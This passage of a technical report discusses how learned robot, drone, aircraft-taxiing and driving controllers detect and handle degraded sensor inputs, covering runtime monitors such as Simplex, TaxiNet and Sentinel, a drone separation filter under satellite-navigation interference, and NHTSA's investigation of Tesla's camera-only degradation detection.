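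That cost may be specific to this design. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (October 2026) found that a readable estimate went together with better control. Their network estimates how much strength each of a robot's joints has left, from 0 to 1, and passes the estimates to the policy. In simulations of the robot Cassie on flat ground, with up to eight weakened joints, this policy scored an average of 52.1 points, compared with 16.9 for a policy that had trained with weakened joints but received no such estimates.

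One possible reason for the different results is that this network receives the last ten actions as well as the observations, while the thruster study's estimator received only observations. A weak joint creates a gap between commanded and actual movement, which is easier to measure with both actions and observations.

### What carries over from actuators to sensors

Both 2026 studies concern faulty actuators. Their training methods also apply to faulty sensors, since a simulator can supply a critic with a sensor's error as easily as with data on a broken thruster. However, the success rates can't be assumed to apply, because feedback affects sensor faults and actuator faults differently.

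When a weak thruster leaves the platform in the wrong place, healthy sensors show the position error. But if the thrusters work and the position reading is wrong by a constant 20 cm, with no other input to contradict it, the platform settles in the wrong place like the hovering drone, in this case 20 cm from the target. Every such run fails the study's 5 cm standard unless the policy can detect the error in some other way. An informed critic can't supply that information during use because it is removed after training.

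A network trained only on actuator faults could also misclassify a sensor fault as an actuator fault. If a knee moves normally but its angle sensor is stuck, the command changes and the reading doesn't, just as when the joint is disabled. A network that can only estimate joint strength would probably give the knee a low estimate, and the policy would then shift load away from a healthy joint. Training on both kinds of fault would help only where another measurement, such as the motion of the body, distinguishes them.

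### Driving questions with missing images

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, could in principle report a bad input in words. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether they do. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs about driving. The researchers gave 12 models the questions with clear images, with images corrupted in 15 ways, such as by fog, motion blur or failed cameras, and with completely black images.

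In the driving data that Xie and colleagues started from, about 79% of the answers about the car's own next movement were "going straight", so a model could score well without using its visual input. They rebalanced the questions to reduce this problem, which *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) also describes.

Some models still did about as well without an image. These are percentages of correct multiple-choice answers:

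| | Other road users, clear image | Other road users, no image | Own car, clear image | Own car, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Random guessing | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |

GPT-4o's 59.5% without an image is well above chance. The question names the camera and gives the object's position in the picture, and a model can use these to guess how the object is moving. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT lost much of their accuracy, so they did rely on the image for these questions. The results for the car's own movement are less informative, since GPT-4o was close to guessing even with a clear image.

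On another scale, which also gives credit for explanations, people's average score for questions about other road users fell from 47.7 to 38.3 when the images were corrupted, while GPT-4o's stayed near 35. GPT-4o scored 36.5 without any image, so its steady score may show only that its answers didn't depend much on the picture, not that it was robust to corruption.

Two further tests looked at whether the models could recognise the corruption:

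- When the question mentioned the corruption, for example by saying that it was snowing, most models' accuracy fell. LLaVA-NeXT lost about 20 percentage points on average. Some answers said that the image was too damaged to tell, which counts as a wrong answer here but would be a useful one in a car.
- When the researchers asked directly what was wrong with the image, some models often knew. The larger LLaVA-1.5 identified 80% of the motion blur cases, yet it answered "going ahead" to driving questions under every kind of corruption.

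The test that mentions the corruption is weaker evidence than the direct question, because a model might respond cautiously to the word "snow" without examining the picture. The single-estimate argument doesn't apply here, because a black or blurred image differs visibly from a clear one. Some models could describe the degradation when asked, but they rarely did so on their own.

All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models. DriveBench also tests written answers, and a system that steers a car might respond differently to a blurred image.

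## Can a separate monitor protect a learned controller?

A runtime monitor can check for bad inputs that a learned controller doesn't report. The monitor runs beside the controller and often needs no access to the controller's network, so engineers can design and test it separately. It can check the controller's inputs, its outputs, or the vehicle's resulting state.

### Inputs, outputs and the resulting state

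Suppose the hovering drone has a learned controller and flies over trees 10 m high.

- A monitor of the inputs checks the height estimate before the controller acts on it. It could flag a jump from 30 m to 35 m in time to prevent a bad command, but it may also flag unusual readings that do no harm.
- A monitor of the outputs checks the commands. It could flag a controller that alternates between full climb and full descent, whatever the reason. A smooth descent to the wrong height would look normal.
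- A monitor of the state checks the safety limit itself, here whether the drone is above 10 m. It ignores faults that don't endanger the drone, but it has to know the true height.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check for: operating conditions the system was not designed for, inputs unlike the training data, and abnormal behaviour in the model's outputs or internal activity.

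Monitors that check outputs and state often detect a problem without identifying its cause. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of learned robotics, gives the example of a gripper that closes but misses a cup. The position estimate may be out of date, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. Only the first of these would be a degraded input.

### The Simplex arrangement

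The standard way to act on a monitor's alarm is the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller, a simple fallback controller, and a decision module that monitors the state and switches to the fallback when the state approaches the edge of a safe region. Engineers have to verify only the fallback controller and the decision module, so the complex controller can be an unverified neural network.

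*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes how designers can compute the safe region from a linear model of the vehicle. For the drone, let e be its height relative to the 30 m target and v its climb rate. One possible region is

e²/400 + v²/16 < 1

Suppose the fallback controller commands an acceleration of −0.04e − v. In still air, the sum on the left then never grows, so if the handover happens anywhere inside the region, e stays above −20 m and the drone stays above the trees. When the drone is at 18 m and sinking at 2 m/s, the sum is 0.61, so the learned controller may continue. At 14 m and sinking at 3 m/s, the sum is 1.2, and switching then is too late to guarantee that the drone stays above the trees. The decision module therefore has to switch earlier, for example when the sum reaches 0.8.

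The fallback can be as simple as the preset roll and pull-up used by Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback, so even the fallback can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably avoided collisions between simulated F-16s, although the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

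### When the monitor reads the same wrong estimate

Simplex can fail when its sensor data are wrong. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a design in which both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data, so faulty data reach both.

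If the drone's barometer reads 5 m too high, the drone is actually at 5 m when its indicated height is 10 m, the lower edge of the safe region. The drone can therefore hit the trees while the decision module still classifies it as inside the region. Switching to the fallback controller wouldn't remove the error, because that controller uses the same barometer.

If engineers know that the error never exceeds 5 m, they can raise the lower edge by 5 m. Al-Eryani found that every published form of the Simplex guarantee he knew of assumes either that the monitor receives the true state or that its errors are random and bounded. Corrupted sensors satisfy neither assumption, so his observability condition for monitors is needed. He also notes that authenticating a message proves who sent it but not that its content is correct.

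A monitor with its own sensors is less exposed to this problem. Copies of a learned component also tend to share its design faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the arrangement to perception, recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

### TaxiNet and its monitors

An early demonstration of separate monitors used TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller then steers to reduce both. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

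Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the monitors that he and his colleagues at Collins Aerospace added. Three of them estimate the distance from the centreline without the neural network:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's GPS velocity | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is missing or less accurate |
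| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If both of the others are missing |

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. It is meant to help the aircraft resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

The system can command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates and shortens the stopping distance. Suppose an aircraft brakes at 2 m/s² while its heading is off by 3°. It needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s and drifts 1.3 m sideways, close to Boeing's whole allowance. It needs about 6 m to stop from 5 m/s and drifts 0.3 m.

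Cofer's team trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The slides give no failure or false-alarm rates, and the tests used badly trained networks, not faulty sensors.

The monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor resets the GPS monitor's position, and whichever of the two has the better estimate initialises the inertial monitor. If the vision monitor misreads a line, the error could therefore spread to all three. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. The associated conference paper, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), presents the system as a demonstration of how such techniques could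 ensure safe operation.

Later work on taxiing was mainly analysis. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) checks safety properties of the loop formed by the network, controller and aircraft. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) splits Boeing's images into bright and dark and models the network's errors separately for each, because averaging over both could hide poor performance in the dark. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a safety filter to a simulated version of the task. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center use their analysis tools to help meet EASA's assurance objectives for machine learning.

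*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite receivers to landing. A neural network locates visual features and estimates the uncertainty of each. The system then checks whether the features are consistent with one another, as receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) does with satellite signals.

### Finding the faulty sensor behind a bad gait

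TaxiNet's monitors could work out the aircraft's position independently, but a walking robot's monitor may have only the readings that the controller receives. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a monitor can still find and repair a faulty input.

Researchers tested a frozen walking policy, one that cannot be retrained, on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. When they added a constant error of 0.3 rad/s (about 17 degrees per second) to the gyro's turning-rate reading, the robot failed to walk properly in all 16 episodes.

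Their monitor contains a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy. It predicts the targets for the robot's 12 joints as

target = normal gait + correction

The normal gait is a repeating pattern that depends on the commanded speed and the phase, which is how far the robot is through its stride. The correction is a sum of contributions from the policy's 57 inputs, plus a baseline that also depends on the phase. Ziegler and colleagues fitted this surrogate model mainly to 64,000 examples of the policy's inputs and actions. The surrogate never controls the robot.

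The diagnosis has four steps:

1. From healthy runs, the software records the average correction for each joint in each twentieth of the stride, its usual scatter, and the average contribution of each input.
2. During a suspect run, it flags a joint whenever the correction differs from the healthy average by more than two standard deviations.
3. For each flagged correction, it calculates how much more each sensor contributed than usual. A contribution in the abnormal direction raises the sensor's score, and one in the opposite direction lowers it.
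4. It adds up the scores over time and picks the sensor with the highest total.

For example, suppose a knee's correction is normally 0.02 at one point in the stride, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and is now 0.08, an excess of 0.06. If the gyro contributes 0.05 more than usual, a thigh sensor 0.02 more and the gravity reading 0.01 less, the gyro gets the highest score, so the method weights each unusual reading by its likely effect on the legs.

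The repair changes only the selected sensor's input. If the reading normally varies a lot during a stride, the software replaces it with the healthy average for that phase of the stride. For most other sensors, the software estimates a constant error from a slow running average and subtracts that error from the reading. This assumes that a lasting difference from the healthy average is an error. If the robot were turning steadily, the repair could remove a correct gyro reading.

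The main test covered 20 faults, including offsets, drift and stuck readings, in 640 episodes of 20 seconds. Half the episodes included a push. An episode counted as walking if the robot stayed up and kept close to its commanded velocity.

| Method of choosing the sensor to repair | Correct sensor, of 37 faults | Walked, of 640 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Surrogate, during the run | – | 382 |
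| Surrogate, from earlier faulty runs | 27 | 429 |
| Gradients from inside the policy | 33 | 408 |
| Boosted trees, a different surrogate | 5 | 277 |
| Largest deviation from normal readings | 8 | 248 |
| Correct sensor supplied by the researchers | 37 | 451 |

The boosted-tree surrogate predicted the policy's healthy actions almost exactly as well as the main surrogate, but it identified only five faults. An accurate imitation of a policy can therefore be poor at diagnosis. Even when the researchers supplied the identity of the faulty sensor, the robot failed in 189 episodes, so better diagnosis alone would not have prevented those failures.

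The 382 episodes are the fairest measure of a working monitor, because the software had to detect the fault as well as diagnose and repair it. The software raised an alarm in 454 of the 640 faulty episodes and in none of the 64 fault-free ones. With so few fault-free episodes, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.7% per episode.

A simpler detector counted readings more than two standard deviations from normal. It never raised an alarm, so the number of episodes with walking stayed at 259. Ziegler and colleagues tried only one threshold for it, the highest one-second count in healthy runs. If those runs included pushes, as the fault-free test episodes did, a push may have set the threshold far above the count one bad sensor would produce. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the surrogate-based detector's advantage came from the surrogate itself, because that detector's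 alarm rule required abnormal behaviour to persist.

The monitor could not raise an alarm until 5.48 seconds into an episode, and it raised 444 of its 454 alarms at that moment. Every fault was present from the start of the episode. A later fault could take much longer to detect, because the alarm rule requires roughly three-quarters of all one-second windows so far to look abnormal. After ten seconds of healthy walking, a new fault would take about 30 seconds to trigger an alarm.

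The choice of faults also favoured the method. Ziegler and colleagues had picked some faults during development because early versions of the diagnosis worked well on them. With diagnosis from earlier runs, repair raised the share of episodes with walking from 32% to 76% on these faults, but only from 47% to 60% on the others.

The method also helped two other simulated robots, with separately fitted surrogates. The Go1 walked in 305 of 352 episodes, up from 197, and the ANYmal C walked in 265, up from 162. However, the method that uses the policy's internal gradients did better on these robots. All the results come from one policy in simulation, with one faulty sensor unit at a time.

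### Planning for the worst position error

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) studies a monitor that is not designed to detect faults. In the study, delivery drones follow fixed routes through shared airspace. Each drone broadcasts its position and speed, and a learned policy, trained with accurate satellite navigation, commands it to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The study counts a near mid-air collision whenever two drones come within 100 m of each other.

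The simulated interference changes each true value as follows:

observed value = (1 − R) × true value + R × false value

R is the severity, from 0 to 1. An opponent chooses the false value to make the traffic look safer than it is. The false value can differ from the truth by at most 60 m in each horizontal direction and 2 m/s in speed, so the observed position is wrong by at most 60R m in each direction.

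The software doesn't have the value of R, so the designer assumes a maximum, Rmax. The uncertainty set contains every traffic state within 60 × Rmax metres and 2 × Rmax m/s of the observed one. With Rmax = 0.7, the limits are 42 m and 1.4 m/s.

From this set, the software picks a worst-case state, the one with the lowest safety score:

h = distance² − 100² − α × distance × closing speed

The constant α sets how much the closing speed matters. Suppose one drone appears to be following another 200 m behind, at the same speed. In the worst case, each is 42 m closer to the other than it appears, and their observed speeds are wrong by 1.4 m/s in opposite directions. The true distance is then 116 m, and the gap is closing at 2.8 m/s.

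The published formula always shifts both drones by the full 42 m in each direction, even when this moves them past each other. Drones that are 10 m apart sideways, for example, end up 74 m apart with their sides swapped, so the result isn't always the most dangerous state in the set.

Zongo and Wei compared two uses of the worst-case state:

- Observation filtering gives the worst-case state to the policy as its input. The following drone's policy receives a distance of 116 m and chooses its own response.
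- Action filtering leaves the policy's input alone and checks its command. It accepts a command only if h keeps at least 80% of its value over the next second.

With α = 5 seconds, the score in the example is 1,832, so the next score must be at least 1,466. Holding speed would give 1,229, and slowing down would give 3,270. The action filter therefore replaces "hold" with "slow down". A well-trained policy might also choose to slow down if it received the worst-case state.

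In busier traffic the two methods gave very different results. With about 65 drones per episode, action filtering made no measurable difference to the number of near collisions. Observation filtering with Rmax = 0.7 reduced them by 90% on average:

| Severity R | Near collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
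| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method looks. The action filter evaluates only the next second, while the policy learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer time. Overriding one command can break such a sequence. Their results support this explanation, because giving the closing speed more weight made the action filter intervene earlier and perform worse but hardly affected observation filtering. A safety score trained together with the policy might work better than this hand-designed one.

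Action filtering has the advantage that its designers can prove an accepted command satisfies the safety condition, whereas observation filtering depends entirely on how the policy responds. In this simulation, however, satisfying a one-second condition did not reduce near collisions.

Observation filtering assumes a bound on the degradation but does not detect it, so the filter runs all the time, even when navigation is perfect. At R = 0, near collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. These counts are small, but Zongo and Wei attribute the increase to excess caution. A detector could switch the filter on only when needed, but it would have to recognise silent degradation.

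The filter's effectiveness therefore depends on Rmax. Near collisions stayed high once R reached 0.25 with Rmax = 0.1, but the filter still helped at R = 1 with Rmax = 0.7, even though errors could exceed the assumed bound. Zongo and Wei suggest values of 0.7 to 1 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs. They did not measure how much the extra caution delays deliveries, and they assumed that every drone's heading is correct. An opponent who could falsify headings might make a head-on approach look like a crossing.

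### Detectors that learn from normal operation

Recorded faults are scarce, so many anomaly detectors train only on normal data. They can learn what normal readings look like, how readings normally change, or how steadily the policy normally plans. For the hovering drone, the three approaches would respond differently:

| What the detector examines | Height stuck at 30 m during a climb | Constant 5 m bias | Unusual but harmless input |
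|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of one reading | Misses | Misses | May raise a false alarm |
| Error in the predicted next reading | Catches | Catches only the onset | May raise a false alarm |
| Consistency of successive actions | Catches only if the plans conflict | Misses | No alarm if the policy copes |

#### Reconstruction error

A reconstruction detector usually contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Because the network is trained only on normal data, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar data badly, and a large error triggers the alarm. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) applies this method to single sensor channels. An LSTM network retains information from earlier inputs, so it can learn patterns over time, but a detector that examines one channel can't detect contradictions between two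 channels. According to the paper, few researchers have rigorously tested such detectors on actuators with controlled faults and changing operating conditions.

Detectors that learn only from normal data have trouble with believable values. In *PIA*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) compared six statistical and neural detectors with a set of physical residuals on simulated attacks against a water network. The residuals checked, for example, whether the change in a tank's level matched the flow in and out. Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, wrote the residuals and refined them on normal data. The physical residuals had an F1 score of 0.878, compared with 0.504 for the best of the other detectors. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found, and has a maximum of 1. The residuals also detected attacks that replayed old readings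 to hide what was happening.

#### Predicted transitions

A transition detector, like the surprise-based method for shutting off failed sensors, compares each reading with a learned prediction. It can detect a height reading that fails to change during a climb, but it may miss a slow drift, just as a Kalman filter does.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test a learned prediction about safety instead of individual readings. A network assigns each state a danger score, which is at least 1 outside the safe region and should not rise on average while the system runs. The monitor starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it at every step by

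1 + λ × change in the danger score

where λ sets the sensitivity. If λ is 5 and the score rises by 0.02 at every step, the evidence grows by 10% each time and passes 20 after 32 steps. An alarm at 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over a whole run, however long the run lasts, provided the monitor chooses λ before each new change.

In a test with a learned robot policy, this monitor and a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. An alarm means that the danger score no longer fits the system's behaviour, not necessarily that an accident is near. The monitor calculates the score from the observed state, so, like Simplex, it can fail when the state estimate is wrong.

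#### Consistency of successive actions

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor for robot policies that plan several actions ahead. A policy might plan 16 actions, carry out eight and then plan again, so the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may hit the obstacle.

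These policies choose plans partly at random, so two can differ even when nothing is wrong. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit that 95% of successful calibration runs stay below.

In one test, two simulated robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and they succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that flagged unfamiliar observations raised a false alarm in every successful run. Sentinel's consistency check raised one in only 7% of successful runs and caught 99% of the failures. Unfamiliar input was a poor sign of failure in this task, though a detector of that kind performed well in another task.

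The consistency check caught only 44% of failures in which the robot steadily did the wrong thing. Sentinel therefore also sends video to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. Together they caught 93% of these failures, but false alarms rose by 7 points. The model, which was GPT-4o in some tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled task but too slow to prevent a collision. On a real robot that pushed a chair, the combination caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

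*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines Sentinel with a method for tracing failures to particular training demonstrations. *ActProbe* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the consistency check by comparing single successive plans. It also measures the size of the actions, since oversized corrections often precede a failure.

Sentinel's tests changed the size and position of objects, but not the sensors. A drone whose barometer reads 5 m too high would plan the same steady hover every time, so the consistency check would miss the error. A model that processes video from a working camera might detect that the treetops are too close.

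## How has degradation detection worked in products that rely on one kind of sensor?

A drone can use its camera to detect an error in its barometer because the two measure different things. A product with only one kind of sensor has to detect degradation from the readings themselves. Tesla's driver-assistance system does this with cameras, and most automated insulin pumps do it with a single glucose sensor.

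### Tesla's move to cameras alone

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Teslas used to have a forward radar as well as cameras, but from May 2021 the company delivered new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar. At first, according to Electrek, Tesla limited Autosteer in these cars to 75 mph and set a longer minimum following distance. Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in February 2022. By then the Autosteer limit was 80 mph, but InsideEVs (2022) noted that the minimum following distance was still longer than in cars with radar.

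*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how Tesla developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. It is separate from a longer following distance, which gives the car more time if it detects an obstacle late but doesn't detect that the view is poor.

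Tesla has not explained publicly how the detection works, but the regulator, NHTSA, names two components in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026): Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. NHTSA asks how many training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, and where Tesla set the classification threshold. Both components are therefore probably trained classifiers, which score an image and trigger a response when the score crosses the threshold.

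A blocked camera is relatively easy to detect. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, the touchscreen displays an alert if the car detects a blocked camera, and FSD may then perform worse or be unavailable. Motor1's *'The Entire Windshield is Blocked and Blinded'* describes a Cybertruck that warned its driver of "blocked or blinded" cameras in a snowstorm.

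Fog and glare can be harder to recognise, because they can degrade the images silently. Fog reduces an object's contrast with its background according to

visible contrast = true contrast × e^(−βd)

where d is the distance and β describes how thick the fog is. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 100 m, a car 50 m ahead keeps 22% of its contrast. A detector that needs 10% loses sight of the car beyond 77 m.

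Suppose the software that plans the car's path receives only a list of detected vehicles. It can't distinguish a hidden car at 90 m from an empty road, because the list is empty in both cases. A monitor that uses the camera images can infer that visibility is poor if the lane markings fade out much closer than usual. A vehicle that disappears from the images without having turned off or pulled away is another clue. Neither clue is certain, since snow can cover the markings, and a car that the cameras never detected can't disappear from the list.

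### What NHTSA has found so far

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, which is the number equipped with FSD in the listed models and years, not the number with a known fault.

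The case now includes nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover both the original and the updated system.

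The nine crashes in NHTSA's case can't show how often the detection fails, because the case includes only occasions when something went wrong and would leave out any when an alert helped a driver avoid a crash. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

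### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Several ask for the figures that an engineer would need to judge any fault detector:

| NHTSA's request to Tesla | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Which visibility conditions the system can't recognise | The detector's known blind spots |
| The time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, and until it alerts the driver | How late the warnings are |
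| Counts of correct and false detections, and of missed ones, for both failsafe components | The rates of false alarms and missed detections |
| Detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much range the cameras lose |
| Updates that reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they caused | Whether fewer false alarms meant more missed detections |
| The reasons for changing the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removing its chime | Whether Tesla tested how well drivers notice the new alert |

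Tesla may have made the alert less intrusive to avoid distracting drivers. According to *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed*, on the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, earlier versions could give several audible warnings in quick succession, which distracted drivers more than it helped them. If a driver hears 20 warnings a month and only one requires action, the driver will soon learn to ignore them. But a quiet yellow message is also easier to miss when the driver does need to act. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons for the change and any test results.

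Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those for crash data and for false detections. Much of what Tesla submits may never become public. Tesla asked the agency in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep the marked parts of an earlier submission permanently confidential. A later response had no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

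Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) described the open investigation without reporting an outcome. NHTSA is not known to have found the system defective.

### Would radar help or confuse the car?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar made the system worse. "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", he said, according to Teslarati. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the strength of useful information relative to errors. In August 2025, Musk added on X that when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, it is unclear which the car should rely on. The same problem arises when any two channels disagree.

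The argument is somewhat persuasive in clear weather. Suppose a radar mistakes a harmless object, such as an overhead sign, for an obstacle once every 100 km, while the cameras miss a real obstacle once every 100,000 km. Over 100,000 km, the radar would report an obstacle that the cameras don't 1,001 times. It would be wrong 1,000 of those times, so a car that braked every time would be a hazard.

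If the cameras miss a real obstacle once every 10 km in fog, the cameras and radar disagree 11 times over 100 km, and the radar is right in ten of those cases. The best response to the same disagreement therefore depends on visibility. Software that always uses the cameras' reading would work well on a clear day but badly in fog.

Developers that combine cameras, radar and lidar, such as the robotaxi company Waymo, argue that sensors based on different physics can compensate for each other's weaknesses and reveal when one has stopped working. Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, which pass through fog with little loss because the droplets are much smaller, whereas visible light is strongly scattered. Radar also measures speed directly, so it can distinguish moving vehicles from signs and bridges. If radar tracks three moving cars ahead and the cameras detect none, the cameras are probably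 not working properly. The car could respond by warning the driver or slowing down, which would do less harm than emergency braking if the radar turned out to be wrong.

Lidar is less independent of cameras than radar is. It provides its own light, so it works in the dark, but fog scatters that light too. Fog can therefore affect both lidar and cameras, as ice did with duplicate airspeed probes. Radar can't read lane markings, so a car that uses it to detect other vehicles in fog may still be unable to steer safely.

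In private messages that Electrek published, Musk wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed at the time. The site's editor, a frequent critic of Tesla, replied that such radars did exist.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA says the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla's analysis showed radar detected things that cameras missed. That is possible, but the document isn't public, and the title is weak evidence of its contents.

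### Seeing better and knowing when you can't see

Better cameras would reduce the problem but not solve it. Tesla said in April 2025 that direct photon-counting eliminates degradation from glare, according to a second summary with the same title, which closed NHTSA's preliminary evaluation. NHTSA has since asked for tests of the technique in reduced visibility.

In the fog example, suppose a new camera system can detect a car at 5% of its contrast instead of 10%. Its range grows from 77 m to 100 m, which gives the vehicle using it more time to brake. The system still can't see a car at 110 m, and it still needs a way to detect that its range is limited. A degradation threshold chosen for the old images may also be wrong for the new ones. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds after introducing photon-counting.

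The crash statistics in the public debate don't settle either question. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figures for collisions in which an airbag deployed:

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 5.1 to 5.7 million |
| Tesla driven manually with active safety features | About 2.1 million |
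| US average, as estimated by Tesla | About 699,000 |

The fairest comparison in the table is between Teslas with and without FSD engaged, which differ by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.7. Even this comparison measures the car and its driver together, since a driver who notices fog and brakes prevents a collision that FSD might have had. Drivers may also switch FSD off in bad weather. In a June letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

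These numbers don't compare cars with and without radar, or show whether the system detected that its view was impaired. Researchers could test both by driving otherwise identical cars, with and without radar, towards an obstacle in controlled fog and glare. For each run, they would record the distance at which the car detected the obstacle and, separately, whether and when it warned the driver, because a car could detect the obstacle late but warn early, or detect it from further away but never warn.

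### Insulin pumps with one glucose sensor

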